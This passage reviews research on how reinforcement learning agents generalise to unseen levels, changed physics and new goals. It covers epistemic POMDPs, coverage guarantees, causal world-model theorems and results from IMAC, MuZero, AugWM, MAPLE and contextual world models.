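Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, turn this idea into a general account of unseen levels. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. In their *epistemic POMDP*, the agent sees the ordinary state, and the hidden part is which environment it is in. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment the agent might face, and update it on the training data. Each episode then draws one environment from the updated distribution and keeps it fixed.

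If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this POMDP. The best way to generalise is therefore to act well under hidden information, even if the agent sees the full state in every level.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that marks the right one. Standard training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would do better to look through the windows. The map contains all the information the robot needs, but it has seen too few maps to read a new one reliably.

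Ghosh and colleagues tested a similar problem with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item, lost one point for each wrong guess, and kept guessing until it was right or had made 20 guesses. After training on 10,000 images, a standard agent that guessed wrong on a new image repeated the same guess. An agent that tried the labels in order from most to least likely performed equally well in training but better on new images.

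A policy that is best in most environments can still do badly on average. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the possible environments and −100 per step in the rest. Always taking it is the best policy with 99% probability, but its expected reward is −0.01 per step. Choosing at random, with equal probability, between that action and doing nothing halves the expected loss.

Memory can change which action is best. In another example from the paper, one switch pays 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, a second switch does the reverse, and the two environments are equally likely. A policy without memory does best by pressing neither, even though that is the wrong choice in both environments. An agent with memory can press one, see the reward and press the right one from then on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its expected return is 8.5, made up of −0.5 from the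 first step and a discounted total of 9 from later steps. The 2022 paper by Ghosh and colleagues proves that a fixed policy can fall far short of the best adaptive one, however cautious it is. It also shows that the agent needs to remember only how its beliefs about the environment have changed, not the whole episode.

Ghosh and colleagues (2021) provide encouraging but limited practical evidence. They trained four policies on overlapping subsets of 200 Procgen levels, penalising each for straying from their combination. On unseen levels, the combined policy beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. However, the policies learned in the real games, and four policies only crudely approximate a distribution over environments. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) come closer to training in imagination in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline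 Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, where they train NEUBAY on rollouts from a group of learned models.

The weak point of the theory is the prior. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data that never covered part of an environment from an environment that changed after the data was collected. The corridor is a case of missing coverage. A floor that has since become slippery is a harder case, because it contradicts the data. An agent that assumes the floor has not changed will rule out slipping where it used to walk safely. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) deals with this by having the planner keep a joint belief about the current state and which change has occurred, but somebody has to decide which changes are possible.

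*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a world model on a grid world with one special mechanism at a time, then froze it and tested it on unseen pairs of mechanisms. The model's predictions were right 31.6% of the time with no examples of the new dynamics and 69.3% of the time with 256. When the new element was an unfamiliar rule, a gate that blocks sideways movement, examples improved overall accuracy but made the model worse in cases where the gate should have blocked the way. In those cases, it often predicted movement straight through the gate.

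### What partial coverage guarantees

Worst-case planning can work with very incomplete data. Older guarantees for offline learning required full coverage, meaning the recordings had to include everything any policy might do. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, prove that if the data cover one good policy, worst-case planning can do nearly as well as that policy.

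A *concentrability coefficient* measures coverage. In its simplest form, it is the largest ratio, across all pairs of states and actions, between the share of time the good policy spends on a pair and that pair's share of the recordings. If the policy spends 10% of its time crossing a bridge that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio there is 10. If the data never includes the bridge, the ratio is infinite.

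The method keeps every candidate model that fits the recordings nearly as well as the best one. It scores each policy by its value in whichever of these models is worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the highest score. As long as the true environment is among the models kept, no policy's score exceeds its real value. The chosen policy's real value is therefore at least its score, which is at least the good policy's score. So the chosen policy can fall short of the good policy by at most the amount the method undervalued the good policy. That amount depends only on the places the good policy visits.

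With a coefficient C and n recorded transitions, the upper bound on this loss is proportional to √(C/n)/(1 − γ)² and rises slowly with the number of candidate models. A coefficient of 10 instead of 1 therefore requires ten times as much data for the same guarantee. In the corridor example, enough recordings of the known route guarantee a return close to 6, but not one close to the 10 possible through the corridor.

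The policy that the recordings cover may no longer be good when the task changes. If a rockfall blocks the known route, that policy becomes worthless, while the corridor may still yield 10. A new goal causes the same problem when the best path to it runs through unrecorded places. Full coverage of the old environment would solve the problem for a new goal, provided the agent is given the new reward, but not for a change in physics, because the theorem assumes that the data comes from the environment in which the agent will act.

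With some assumptions about structure, the same data can cover more variations. Uehara and Sun show that if each part of the state depends on only a few others, the data needs to cover only those small groups, not every combination of the whole state. Recordings of low friction and of heavy loads could then cover a heavy load on a slippery floor, but only if friction and load affect different parts of the state. If braking distance depends on both, the recordings need to include heavy loads on slippery floors.

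### What an agent must know to cope with many changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines how much an agent must know about its environment to handle changes in general. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. It can therefore predict what happens when something outside the system changes one of them, which a table of correlations can't.

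Their theorem concerns an agent that does well under a very large set of such changes, called local interventions. Each one alters a variable by a fixed rule, such as forcing a lever up or moving an object ten centimetres, and the set includes random mixtures of them. The agent is told which change has occurred but is not retrained. It does well if it has low regret, meaning that its expected reward falls only slightly short of the best achievable. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment and that the decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor classifies a patient's risk.

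Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its reward, except in a negligible set of finely balanced cases. The model's error shrinks to zero as the agent's regret does.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly betting on whether a door is open. With probability q, somebody pushes a lever up, and otherwise somebody forces the door shut. The agent bets on "open" only when q is above 0.625. A perfect bettor switches when the chance of an open door is one half, so pushing the lever up must open the door with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the lever and the door had moved together in the past only because a timer controlled both, pushing the lever would do nothing, and the agent would generally switch at some other point. Repeating this for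 other variables and mixtures recovers the whole model. An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late, so its model is only approximate.

The theorem shows that an agent needs a causal model to cope with all these changes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for known changes, but neither result explains how to get such a model. They stress that an agent can't learn one if its training data doesn't identify it. Recordings in which two variables always move together generally don't reveal which causes the other, so a world model can fit them perfectly and still mispredict what happens when only one of them is changed. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) concludes that current training objectives fail to recover an environment's true dynamics.

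The theorem also does not favour training in imagination over other methods, because the causal knowledge may be implicit in a policy that never had a separate world model. The requirement is also extreme. An agent that only has to handle new layouts from a familiar generator could manage with much less causal knowledge.

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most reinforcement learning, where agents earn rewards by changing the state. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* and apply their result to POMDPs.

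*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a companion result for new goals in an unchanged environment. An agent that can reliably achieve long sequences of sub-goals must have learned the environment's transition probabilities, but one that only pursues immediate outcomes need not have. The learned probabilities can still be inaccurate for rare events. If an agent handles sequences of up to 101 sub-goals with at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the paper's formula allows an error of about 0.005 on a transition whose true probability is 0.001. Such an agent may have learned nothing about a slip that happens one time in a thousand, and a new floor could make that slip common.

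Two papers from early 2026 relax the assumptions further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result on goals to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Success on a benchmark where the coin never moves therefore doesn't show whether the agent knows what the coin does.

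*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent is told which environment it is in. It shows that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that is close to optimal in both must reach that state with different memories in each. For example, if every good policy reaches the state at step 10, a wrong action there reduces the return from that point on by at least 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then any agent within about 0.17 of the best return in both environments must remember something that tells them apart. This is the counterpart of the corridor example, since a robot that forgets its first step can't use what it saw.

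Giving a world model the right causal structure by hand has had mixed results. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without a causal graph on matched data. The graph made no difference to error outside the training distribution when the models could observe everything, but it helped when they saw only part of the environment or when the layout changed. Separately, including interventions in the training data helped the models generalise to larger numbers of agents.

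## Tests on unseen game levels

New levels from a familiar generator should be among the easier variations to handle, because the rules stay the same and the test levels resemble the recorded ones. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents for such levels entirely inside a frozen world model. In five games, their method, IMAC, beat the best of six offline learners by 17% to 47%. This is the most direct evidence so far that behaviour learned only in imagination can transfer to held-out environments. But most of the improvement came from choosing which situations to practise. When the situations were chosen at random, agents trained in the same world model did only about as well as the best offline learner. In most games, even the IMAC agents failed four or five levels in every ten.

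### Procgen and the offline gap

Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun, consists of 16 simple video games. Cobbe (2019), who introduced it with colleagues at OpenAI, argued that a high score on the older Atari benchmark may reflect memorisation, because agents there keep meeting nearly identical states. In Ninja, as in CoinRun, the player has to reach an object at the far end of the level. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes four other games, in which the player looks for a carrot among spikes (Jumper), a piece of cheese in a maze (Maze), the exit from a network of caves (CaveFlyer) and a gem behind locked doors (Heist). In all of these games except CaveFlyer, the agent scores 10 for completing a level and 0 for failing, so an average score of 6 means it completes 60% of levels.

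Before IMAC, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) found in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained offline, from recordings, did worse in new environments than agents that had practised online. Behavioural cloning, the simplest offline method they tested, trains a network to copy the recorded player's action in each situation. When the data came from several environments, it did better in new ones than leading offline reinforcement learning methods and sequence models, which predict actions from the preceding episode much as a language model predicts words. More diverse data improved every method's results in new environments, but more data of the same kind did not.

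Copying's better results are surprising, because reinforcement learning should be able to improve on the recorded player. One possible reason is that offline reinforcement learning methods are usually conservative, assigning low values to actions missing from the data because they can't check them. Suppose two levels contain identical ledges, and the recorded player jumped at one but never at the other. A conservative method will assign a low value to the jump at the second ledge, and the network may learn to base the value of jumping on an irrelevant difference between the levels, such as the background.

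Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the damage comes from this unevenness rather than the amount of conservatism. They study idealised problems in which the unseen environments are transformed copies of the training ones, such as rotations. They prove that, for very wide neural networks, a value function can be arbitrarily pessimistic and still generalise perfectly if it treats equivalent situations alike and ranks the best action clearly first. A much less pessimistic value function can fail if it treats equivalent situations differently.

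They also trained networks on artificial value targets for a simulated two-joint arm, with its shoulder at four points around a circle, then tested them with the shoulder at points all around the circle. With even pessimism, performance stayed close to optimal when the pessimism was ten times the maximum return. With uneven pessimism, performance fell as the pessimism grew. The proof doesn't apply directly to real game levels, because they are not exact rotations of each other, but recordings from 200 levels will almost certainly cover equivalent situations unevenly.

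### How IMAC trains an agent

For each game, Güzel and colleagues recorded a million transitions on 200 levels, none of which were used for testing. One third of the transitions came from agents trained in the real game until they stopped improving, one third from agents about half as good, and one third from random button-pressing. In the five games of the main comparison, rewards appeared only at the end of an episode.

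Güzel and colleagues then trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in several passes. Their model used five passes to generate each frame from the previous four frames and actions. A second network predicted the reward and whether the episode would end. They froze both networks before training the agent.

An IMAC agent's policy processes the game's images with its own network, which also has a memory. It therefore doesn't need the world model at test time, unlike a Dreamer agent's policy.

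Every imagined episode starts from recorded frames of a training level and lasts 5 to 22 steps. The discount factor is 0.985, which gives an effective horizon of about 67 steps. Even a 22-step rollout covers only about 28% of the total discounted weight, and the critic estimates the rest.

IMAC's main addition is a curriculum, an order of training tasks that ideally adjusts to the learner's progress. It adapts a method that Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel developed in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) for agents that practise in real games. As *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains, the method randomly chooses at the start of each episode whether to try a new level or replay an old one. When it replays one, it favours levels from which the agent probably still has much to learn. In Procgen, the original method clearly improved scores on unseen levels. Combined with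 the leading method of the time, it raised them by more than 76% over standard baselines. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that prioritised replay only selects from existing levels and, in its original form, has no guarantee of robustness.

A world model has no level numbers, so IMAC can't choose levels and instead stores up to 2,500 pairs of a starting state and a rollout length. About half the time, the agent trains on a stored pair. Otherwise, IMAC draws a random starting state and length, which may then enter the store. When IMAC picks from the store, 90% of the weight goes to pairs with high scores and 10% to pairs it has not used for a long time.

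The score is based on the temporal-difference error, the difference between what a step delivered and what the critic expected:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

A positive error means that the step went better than expected. For a rollout of T steps from state s₀, the score is

score(s₀) = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} max(0, δ_k).

The maximum discards outcomes that were worse than expected. The inner sum adds up the better-than-expected outcomes from step t onwards, multiplying their weight by γλ (about 0.94 in IMAC) for each further step into the future. The outer sum and the division by T average the result over the rollout.

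Suppose a three-step rollout has errors of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The inner sums are 0.53, 0.57 and 0.50, so the score is about 0.53. A rollout scores 0 if the critic predicts it perfectly or if every step turns out worse than the critic predicted. The agent therefore spends more time on situations where it has just done better than its critic predicted, on the theory that these lie at the edge of its abilities.

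### Results on held-out levels

The table gives average scores on unseen levels over three training runs, with standard deviations for IMAC. The offline reinforcement learning column shows the best score among three standard methods (CQL, IQL and BCQ) for each game. The best baseline may also be one of two sequence models.

| Game | Behavioural cloning | Best offline RL method | Best baseline | IMAC | Gain over best baseline |
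|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.12 | 5.31 | 6.20 ± 0.14 | 17% |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 3.29 | 4.33 | 5.15 ± 0.12 | 19% |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 2.35 | 3.92 | 5.78 ± 0.21 | 47% |
| Maze | 4.03 | 1.98 | 4.32 | 5.41 ± 0.19 | 25% |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 2.21 | 3.12 | 3.87 ± 0.22 | 24% |

In Jumper, IMAC completed about 58% of the unseen levels, compared with about 39% for behavioural cloning. Each game had only three runs, but every gain is several times the variation between runs. Güzel and colleagues also tuned the baselines by grid search, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for the gains. The 35% gain they report in Maze is over behavioural cloning. The gain over the strongest baseline there, a sequence model called Decision Transformer, is 25%.

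The table also shows the same pattern that Mediratta and colleagues found. Behavioural cloning beat all three offline reinforcement learning methods in every game, even though a third of the actions it copied were random.

IMAC's policy never acted in the real game before being tested, so this is a cleaner test of imagination than an earlier Procgen experiment in *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024). In that experiment, the agent first learned from a million steps collected in the real games, then trained for another million on dream-like trajectories from a fixed world model.

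### Where the gain came from

Güzel and colleagues also trained agents in the same world model without the curriculum, drawing starting states and rollout lengths at random. These agents scored very close to the best baseline, with 5.36 against 5.31 in CoinRun, 4.33 against 4.33 in Ninja, 4.11 against 3.92 in Jumper, and 4.55 against 4.68 in Miner, another game in the study. In Jumper, the world model with random rollouts accounts for only 0.19 of IMAC's 1.86-point lead over that baseline, and the curriculum accounts for the other 1.67. Fixing every rollout at 15 steps gave lower scores than random lengths, with 3.78 in Ninja and 3.71 in Jumper.

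Training only in a frozen world model's imagined trajectories did not beat the best way of learning directly from the recordings, but it did much better than the offline reinforcement learning methods, which also try to learn from rewards. In Jumper, training on random imagined rollouts scored 4.11, and the best of those methods scored 2.35.

The curriculum probably matters so much because rewards are rare. If the only reward comes at the end of a level, most rollouts of 5 to 22 steps never reach it. At first, the agent can learn about success only from starting states close to the goal. Once the critic has learned that those states are valuable, reaching one from slightly further back turns out better than the critic predicted, so the earlier states get high scores. The useful starting points move backwards from the goal in this way, and random selection will often miss them. Güzel and colleagues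 did not test this explanation, but it fits the setup. If it is right, the benefit should be smaller in games with frequent rewards.

It is less clear which part of the curriculum produces the gain, because IMAC selects starting states and rollout lengths together and the experiments don't include a version that selects only one of them. The experiments also don include an offline learner that gives similar priority to the most informative recordings, so some of the gain could be a general benefit of better sampling that has little to do with imagination.

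Güzel and colleagues also report that the curriculum became harder by itself. In CoinRun, after about 4 million of the 5 million training steps, IMAC began choosing much longer rollouts than random selection did. They interpret this as a more capable agent moving on to longer tasks, but the scoring formula may have contributed. It counts a late error once for every step before it, so the sum has more terms for longer rollouts. If every step has the same positive error, a 22-step rollout gets more than twice the score of a 5-step one. The pseudocode in the paper uses a simpler score, the average positive error, which doesn't have this bias. The bias can't explain why the shift came so late, but it makes rollout length a poor measure of difficulty.

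The paper's example frames, which progress from simple layouts to complex ones, have a similar problem. *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2024) found that learning in Procgen gradually shifts from easy levels to hard ones even when nobody orders the levels. The gain in test scores is much better evidence for IMAC's curriculum than the apparent increase in difficulty in the frames.

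The scoring rule also has a weakness that is specific to learned simulators. Suppose the world model produces a coin from some state half the time, although the real game never has one there. A critic that has learned the average will predict too little half the time and too much the other half. Because the score keeps only the positive errors, it never falls to zero, and the agent will keep returning to a situation where it can learn nothing true about the real game. In a real game, the same rule could also waste time on random events, but those events would be part of the game. IMAC's results suggest that this problem did not severely harm training in most games, though how often it happened is unknown.

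### How far the scores show transfer

A low score on unseen levels can be hard to distinguish from chance. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that random button-pressing on held-out levels in Procgen's easy mode scores an average of 3.28 in CoinRun, 3.15 in Heist and 1.17 in Miner. IMAC's 6.20 in CoinRun is far above the random score, and subtracting that score from both methods' results increases its lead over behavioural cloning from 17% to 44%. In Heist, however, IMAC scored 2.91, slightly less than random play. The comparison is approximate because Güzel and colleagues don't state which difficulty mode they used, but the Heist result gives little reason to think that anything transferred.

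Agents trained on Heist may generally learn the training levels and little else. Keshari trained agents in the real game with PPO, and after 25 million steps they scored 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. IMAC's poor result could have the same cause, or its agent may never have learned to play Heist at all. Scores on the training levels would distinguish the two explanations, but Güzel and colleagues don't report them for any game. Without them, readers also can't calculate IMAC's generalisation gap as Kirk and colleagues define it.

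Small differences in score between papers also mean little if the agents choose actions in different ways. Keshari tested the same trained policies in Miner with two ways of choosing actions. On unseen levels, they averaged 5.93 when they drew actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, but 0.60, which is below random play, when they always took the most probable action. One likely reason is that a policy without randomness can get stuck repeating the same mistake.

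DreamerV3 scored much higher than IMAC in most of these games. Hafner and colleagues report scores of 9.86 in CoinRun, 9.82 in Ninja, 9.17 in Jumper and 9.42 in CaveFlyer after DreamerV3 had collected 50 million steps of its own experience online. The difference was smaller in Maze, where DreamerV3 scored 6.85 and IMAC scored 5.41. The two evaluations followed different protocols, and DreamerV3 had 50 times as many real steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from a frozen model.

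The test also involves less novelty than "unseen levels" may suggest. The test levels come from the same generator as the recorded ones, and the imagined episodes all start in recorded levels. In Maze, the whole layout is normally on the screen, so a rollout mostly moves the player through a maze that is already in the data. In CoinRun, the view scrolls with the player, so the world model has to generate each new part of the level as it appears.

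Güzel and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to imagined experiences that go beyond the recordings, but they don't measure how much new terrain their model generates. IMAC beat the best baseline in both Maze and CoinRun, so new terrain is probably not the whole explanation. The agent may also benefit from trying many different actions in the same 200 levels, which would teach it more about the game's rules than copying one recorded action per frame.

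An agent may fail a new level because it learned something false about the game from the world model, or because what it learned is true only of the training levels. A better world model would help in the first case but do little in the second. The world model's accuracy on the training levels and the unseen ones would help to distinguish these cases, but Güzel and colleagues don't report it for either.

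A world model's accuracy on new levels can be measured. *Jasmine* (2025), an open-source codebase for training world models, includes a CoinRun study with 50 million frames in which every episode has its own seed and the test episodes are separate from the training ones. The study compares rollouts with held-out episodes. Training loss is a poor substitute for this comparison, because two versions of a world model had nearly identical results on the training measures but produced rollouts of clearly different quality. A similar test of IMAC would start the world model from frames of unseen levels and compare its predictions with the real game. Much lower accuracy than on the training levels would suggest that the model had partly memorised those 200 levels.

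### Planning with a learned model on new levels and tasks

In an older paper, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) separated the benefits of learning a model from those of planning with it. They studied MuZero, an agent whose model predicts rewards, values and its own actions instead of images. MuZero searches through possible futures in this model before every move, including on the test levels, and collects its data online. These results therefore concern learned models in general, not training in a frozen one.

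The agents trained on 500 Procgen levels in hard mode, for 30 million frames per game. On a scale where 0 and 1 are each game's reference minimum and maximum, MuZero averaged 0.50 on unseen levels, and a similar agent without a model averaged 0.36. When Anand and colleagues had the second agent learn a model but not plan with it, its score rose to 0.45. Almost two thirds of MuZero's advantage therefore came from learning a model, which presumably gave the network a better internal description of the game, and the rest came from planning with the model.

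Training MuZero to make additional predictions helped even more than planning did. Its score rose to 0.57 when it also learned to reconstruct the images, and to 0.64 when it learned to predict its own future internal representations. Reconstruction also made the model better at tracking details such as the positions of characters and enemies. These additions made almost no difference to scores on unseen levels when MuZero trained on 10 levels, but a large difference when it trained on 100 or more.

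New tasks were much harder than new levels. Anand and colleagues tested the same agents in Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. The tasks share the same physics, but each has its own reward.

| | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, 10 training tasks | 97.6% | 26.5% |
| No model, 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 6.8% |
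| MuZero, 45 training tasks | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| No model, 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 10.8% |

MuZero did better on new tasks than the agent without a model, but it still failed about three quarters of the time or more. Adding image reconstruction, which had helped in Procgen, made little difference. With it, MuZero's success rate on new tasks was 25.0% after training on 10 tasks and 18.5% after training on 45. When only the goal's position was new, both agents succeeded almost every time, although in that test they received the exact state instead of images.

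Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor results on new tasks. The model learned mostly from data about the training tasks, so it may be inaccurate in the situations that a new task requires. MuZero's model also represents only what helps to predict rewards and values, so it may leave out objects that were irrelevant to the training tasks. The agent must also discover which actions earn rewards in the new task. After 10 million steps of practice on the new tasks, MuZero's success rate rose to 94.1% in the 10-task version and 76.7% in the 45-task version. The agent without a model reached 80.1% and 78.1%, so the learned model gave no lasting advantage in the larger version.

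So the agent scores low before practice partly because it has no information about the new goal. To test whether the model itself transfers, an experiment would have to supply the new reward and let the agent train or plan again with the old dynamics.

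## Tests with changed physics, harder puzzles and new goals

Unlike a new game level, a heavier robot or a slippery floor changes the rules of the environment, so a frozen world model can be wrong even in situations that its recordings cover well. If the recordings span a range of physics, agents trained in imagination do nearly as well inside that range as agents trained for each setting. Outside it, their results vary from slightly worse to almost total failure, depending on the task. There is less evidence about harder puzzles and new goals, and most of it is indirect.

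### Distorting the model

When every recording comes from one robot in one setting, a designer can still vary the physics by distorting the world model. Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, did this for simulated running and walking robots. Their method, AugWM, multiplies the change between one state and the next by random factors before the policy learns from it:

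new next state = s + z × (s′ − s),

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, and z a list of factors, one for each number in the state. If the model predicts that a push will raise the robot's speed by 0.5 metres per second and the factor is 0.8, the policy learns from a rise of 0.4, as if the robot were heavier. The policy also receives z as an input, so it can learn a different response to each distortion. AugWM distorts recorded transitions as well as imagined ones, so its policy does not learn from imagination alone.

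At test time, the agent has to estimate z. It fits a simple linear model to its movements so far in the episode and divides the change this model predicts by the change the world model predicts. In the example, 0.4 divided by 0.5 gives 0.8. The linear model became accurate in fewer than 100 steps, and fitting it requires no rewards.

Ball and colleagues tested the policies on robots whose mass and damping differed from those in the recordings. The tests covered 49 combinations for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, with each property between 0.25 and 1.75 times its recorded value, and 25 for Walker2d, between 0.5 and 1.5 times. The recordings contain only one combination, so every other combination requires extrapolation. The comparison method, MOPO, also trains on imagined rollouts, but instead of altering the dynamics, it subtracts a penalty from the reward where its models are uncertain.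 The table gives average returns over all combinations.

| Source of the recordings | HalfCheetah, MOPO | HalfCheetah, AugWM | Walker2d, MOPO | Walker2d, AugWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 2,303 | 2,818 | 569 | 706 |
| Training history of a partly trained policy | 3,447 | 3,948 | 946 | 1,317 |
| Partly trained policy | 2,954 | 2,967 | 1,477 | 1,614 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 1,590 | 2,885 | 1,062 | 2,521 |

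Five of the eight gains were statistically significant. The largest came from the recordings that included an expert, and the gain for HalfCheetah with a partly trained policy was negligible.

AugWM should work if, for every state and action, some choice of factors brings the model's prediction close to what really happens. Changes in mass partly meet this condition. Doubling a cart's mass halves the change in speed from a given push, which a factor of 0.5 reproduces. But a heavier robot doesn't fall more slowly, so the right factors depend on what the robot is doing. The agent therefore keeps re-estimating them.

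AugWM's scaling factors suit changes to the robot's body less well. When Ball and colleagues enlarged HalfCheetah's limbs, AugWM scored 5,194 with every factor left at 1, compared with 4,891 for MOPO. Estimating the factors lowered AugWM's score to 4,968. The linear model used for estimation may have been too simple, or no scaling may match a robot with different limbs. Estimation did help with a four-legged robot that had one crippled leg, where AugWM scored 1,680 with estimation and 1,572 without it, compared with 1,370 for MOPO.

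In a separate test, Ball and colleagues gave the method the true factors for a HalfCheetah with 1.5 times the usual mass and damping. The resulting policy beat one that had practised on the heavier robot for 100,000 steps, even though it was trained with starting states and rewards from the original robot. Recordings of the original robot can therefore be enough if the designer knows exactly how the dynamics have changed. Designers rarely know this in practice, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right distortion.

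### Working out which model is right

MAPLE, another method from 2021, trains a policy to infer which dynamics it faces. In *Offline Model-based Adaptable Policy Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues fit 20 models to the same recordings and keep 14. Each imagined rollout runs for up to 10 steps in one of these models, chosen at random. A recurrent network summarises the states and actions so far and passes the summary to the policy. When the best action differs between two models, the policy gets more reward if the summary distinguishes them, so training favours summaries that identify the model.

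This is a practical version of looking into the untried corridor before committing. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the advantage of such a policy over a conservative one. The bound is what the conservative policy loses by staying in familiar territory, minus the reward lost while probing and any further loss if probing leaves the agent in a worse position. Probing is therefore a poor idea where one wrong step ends the episode.

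But MAPLE probably can't infer most changes in physics. Models fitted to the same recordings tend to make similar predictions wherever the data is plentiful. A heavier robot would move differently even in those situations, but all 14 models will predict the old robot's movements, so the policy gets no practice with anything else there. Chen and colleagues tested MAPLE only under the physics of its recordings, so their results show how well it handles gaps in the data, not whether it can interpolate or extrapolate to new physics. It scored higher than the other offline methods in their comparison on seven of 12 datasets from three simulated robots.

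Even for gaps in the data, the group of models has to be large. With 50 models of Walker2d and 10-step rollouts, MAPLE reached a normalised return of nearly 0.7. With 40-step rollouts it did worse than MOPO, although the policy earned about as much per step inside the models as it had with 10-step rollouts. The policy had apparently learned to adapt to those 50 models but not to Walker2d itself. Using 200 models raised the score for 40-step rollouts to about 0.8. A version with 200 models took ten times as long to train as the original.

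Later work also addresses decisions in parts of the environment that the recordings miss. Examples are *Diversification of Adaptive Policy for Effective Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Zhao and colleagues, and the NEUBAY method of Ni, Derman and colleagues.

### Recording a range of physics

An agent that can gather data under many settings has less need of artificial distortions. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) sampled 100 values of a physical property and let DreamerV3 collect its own experience across them. The tasks were CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and a two-legged walker. One version of the agent isn't given the property's value, while another, called a contextual world model, uses it as an input to the model's predictions, the actor and the critic.

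Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 metres per second squared in training and from 0.98 to 19.6 in testing. Pole length ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 in training and from 0.1 to 1.0 in testing. The strength of the walker's motors ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 in testing. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained at or near the tested setting scores 1. The first figure in each cell is for values inside the training range and the second is for values outside it.

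| Task and varied property | Trained at one value | Trained on a range, value hidden | Trained on a range, value given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images, pole length | 0.68 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.37 |
| Walker from state readings, gravity | 0.90 / 0.56 | 0.97 / 0.76 | 0.99 / 0.81 |
| Walker from state readings, motor strength | 0.89 / 0.48 | 0.96 / 0.57 | 1.00 / 0.67 |
| Walker from state readings, both | 0.84 / 0.52 | 0.97 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.68 |

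In these tasks, agents trained on a range of values for a property get nearly all the available score within that range, even if they aren't told the value. They do much worse outside the training range, and telling them the value doesn't reliably fix this. When both of the walker's properties were outside the range, the agent that received their values did worse than the one that didn't.

The poor result in the first row is probably due more to the images than to the physics. When CartPole agents received exact state readings, even the agent trained at a single pole length scored 0.995 outside the range. The best way to balance the pole evidently changes little with its length, but an agent that works from images has to recognise a pole longer than any it has seen. Prasanna and colleagues found that the contextual model approximated such a pole by adding pixels to the longest one seen in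 training, while a model that received the length as part of its observation drew only the longest pole seen in training.

A contextual model can also imagine rollouts at a gravity absent from its training data. Prasanna and colleagues didn't train their policy in such rollouts, but they propose doing so as a next step. This approach would resemble AugWM, except that the model would have learned the effect of gravity from data, so the designer wouldn't have to guess a distortion.

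A robot often has no way to measure the property that changed. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, the successor to this work, infers it from recent observations and actions. Its method, DALI, trains a network to summarise that history as a few numbers that help predict the next observation, and feeds the summary to DreamerV3's world model. In Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, all the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 inside the training range for gravity and string length. Outside it, the best version of DALI scored 0.37 from state readings and 0.27 from images. The better of two contextual models that received the true gravity and string length scored 0.28 and 0.24.

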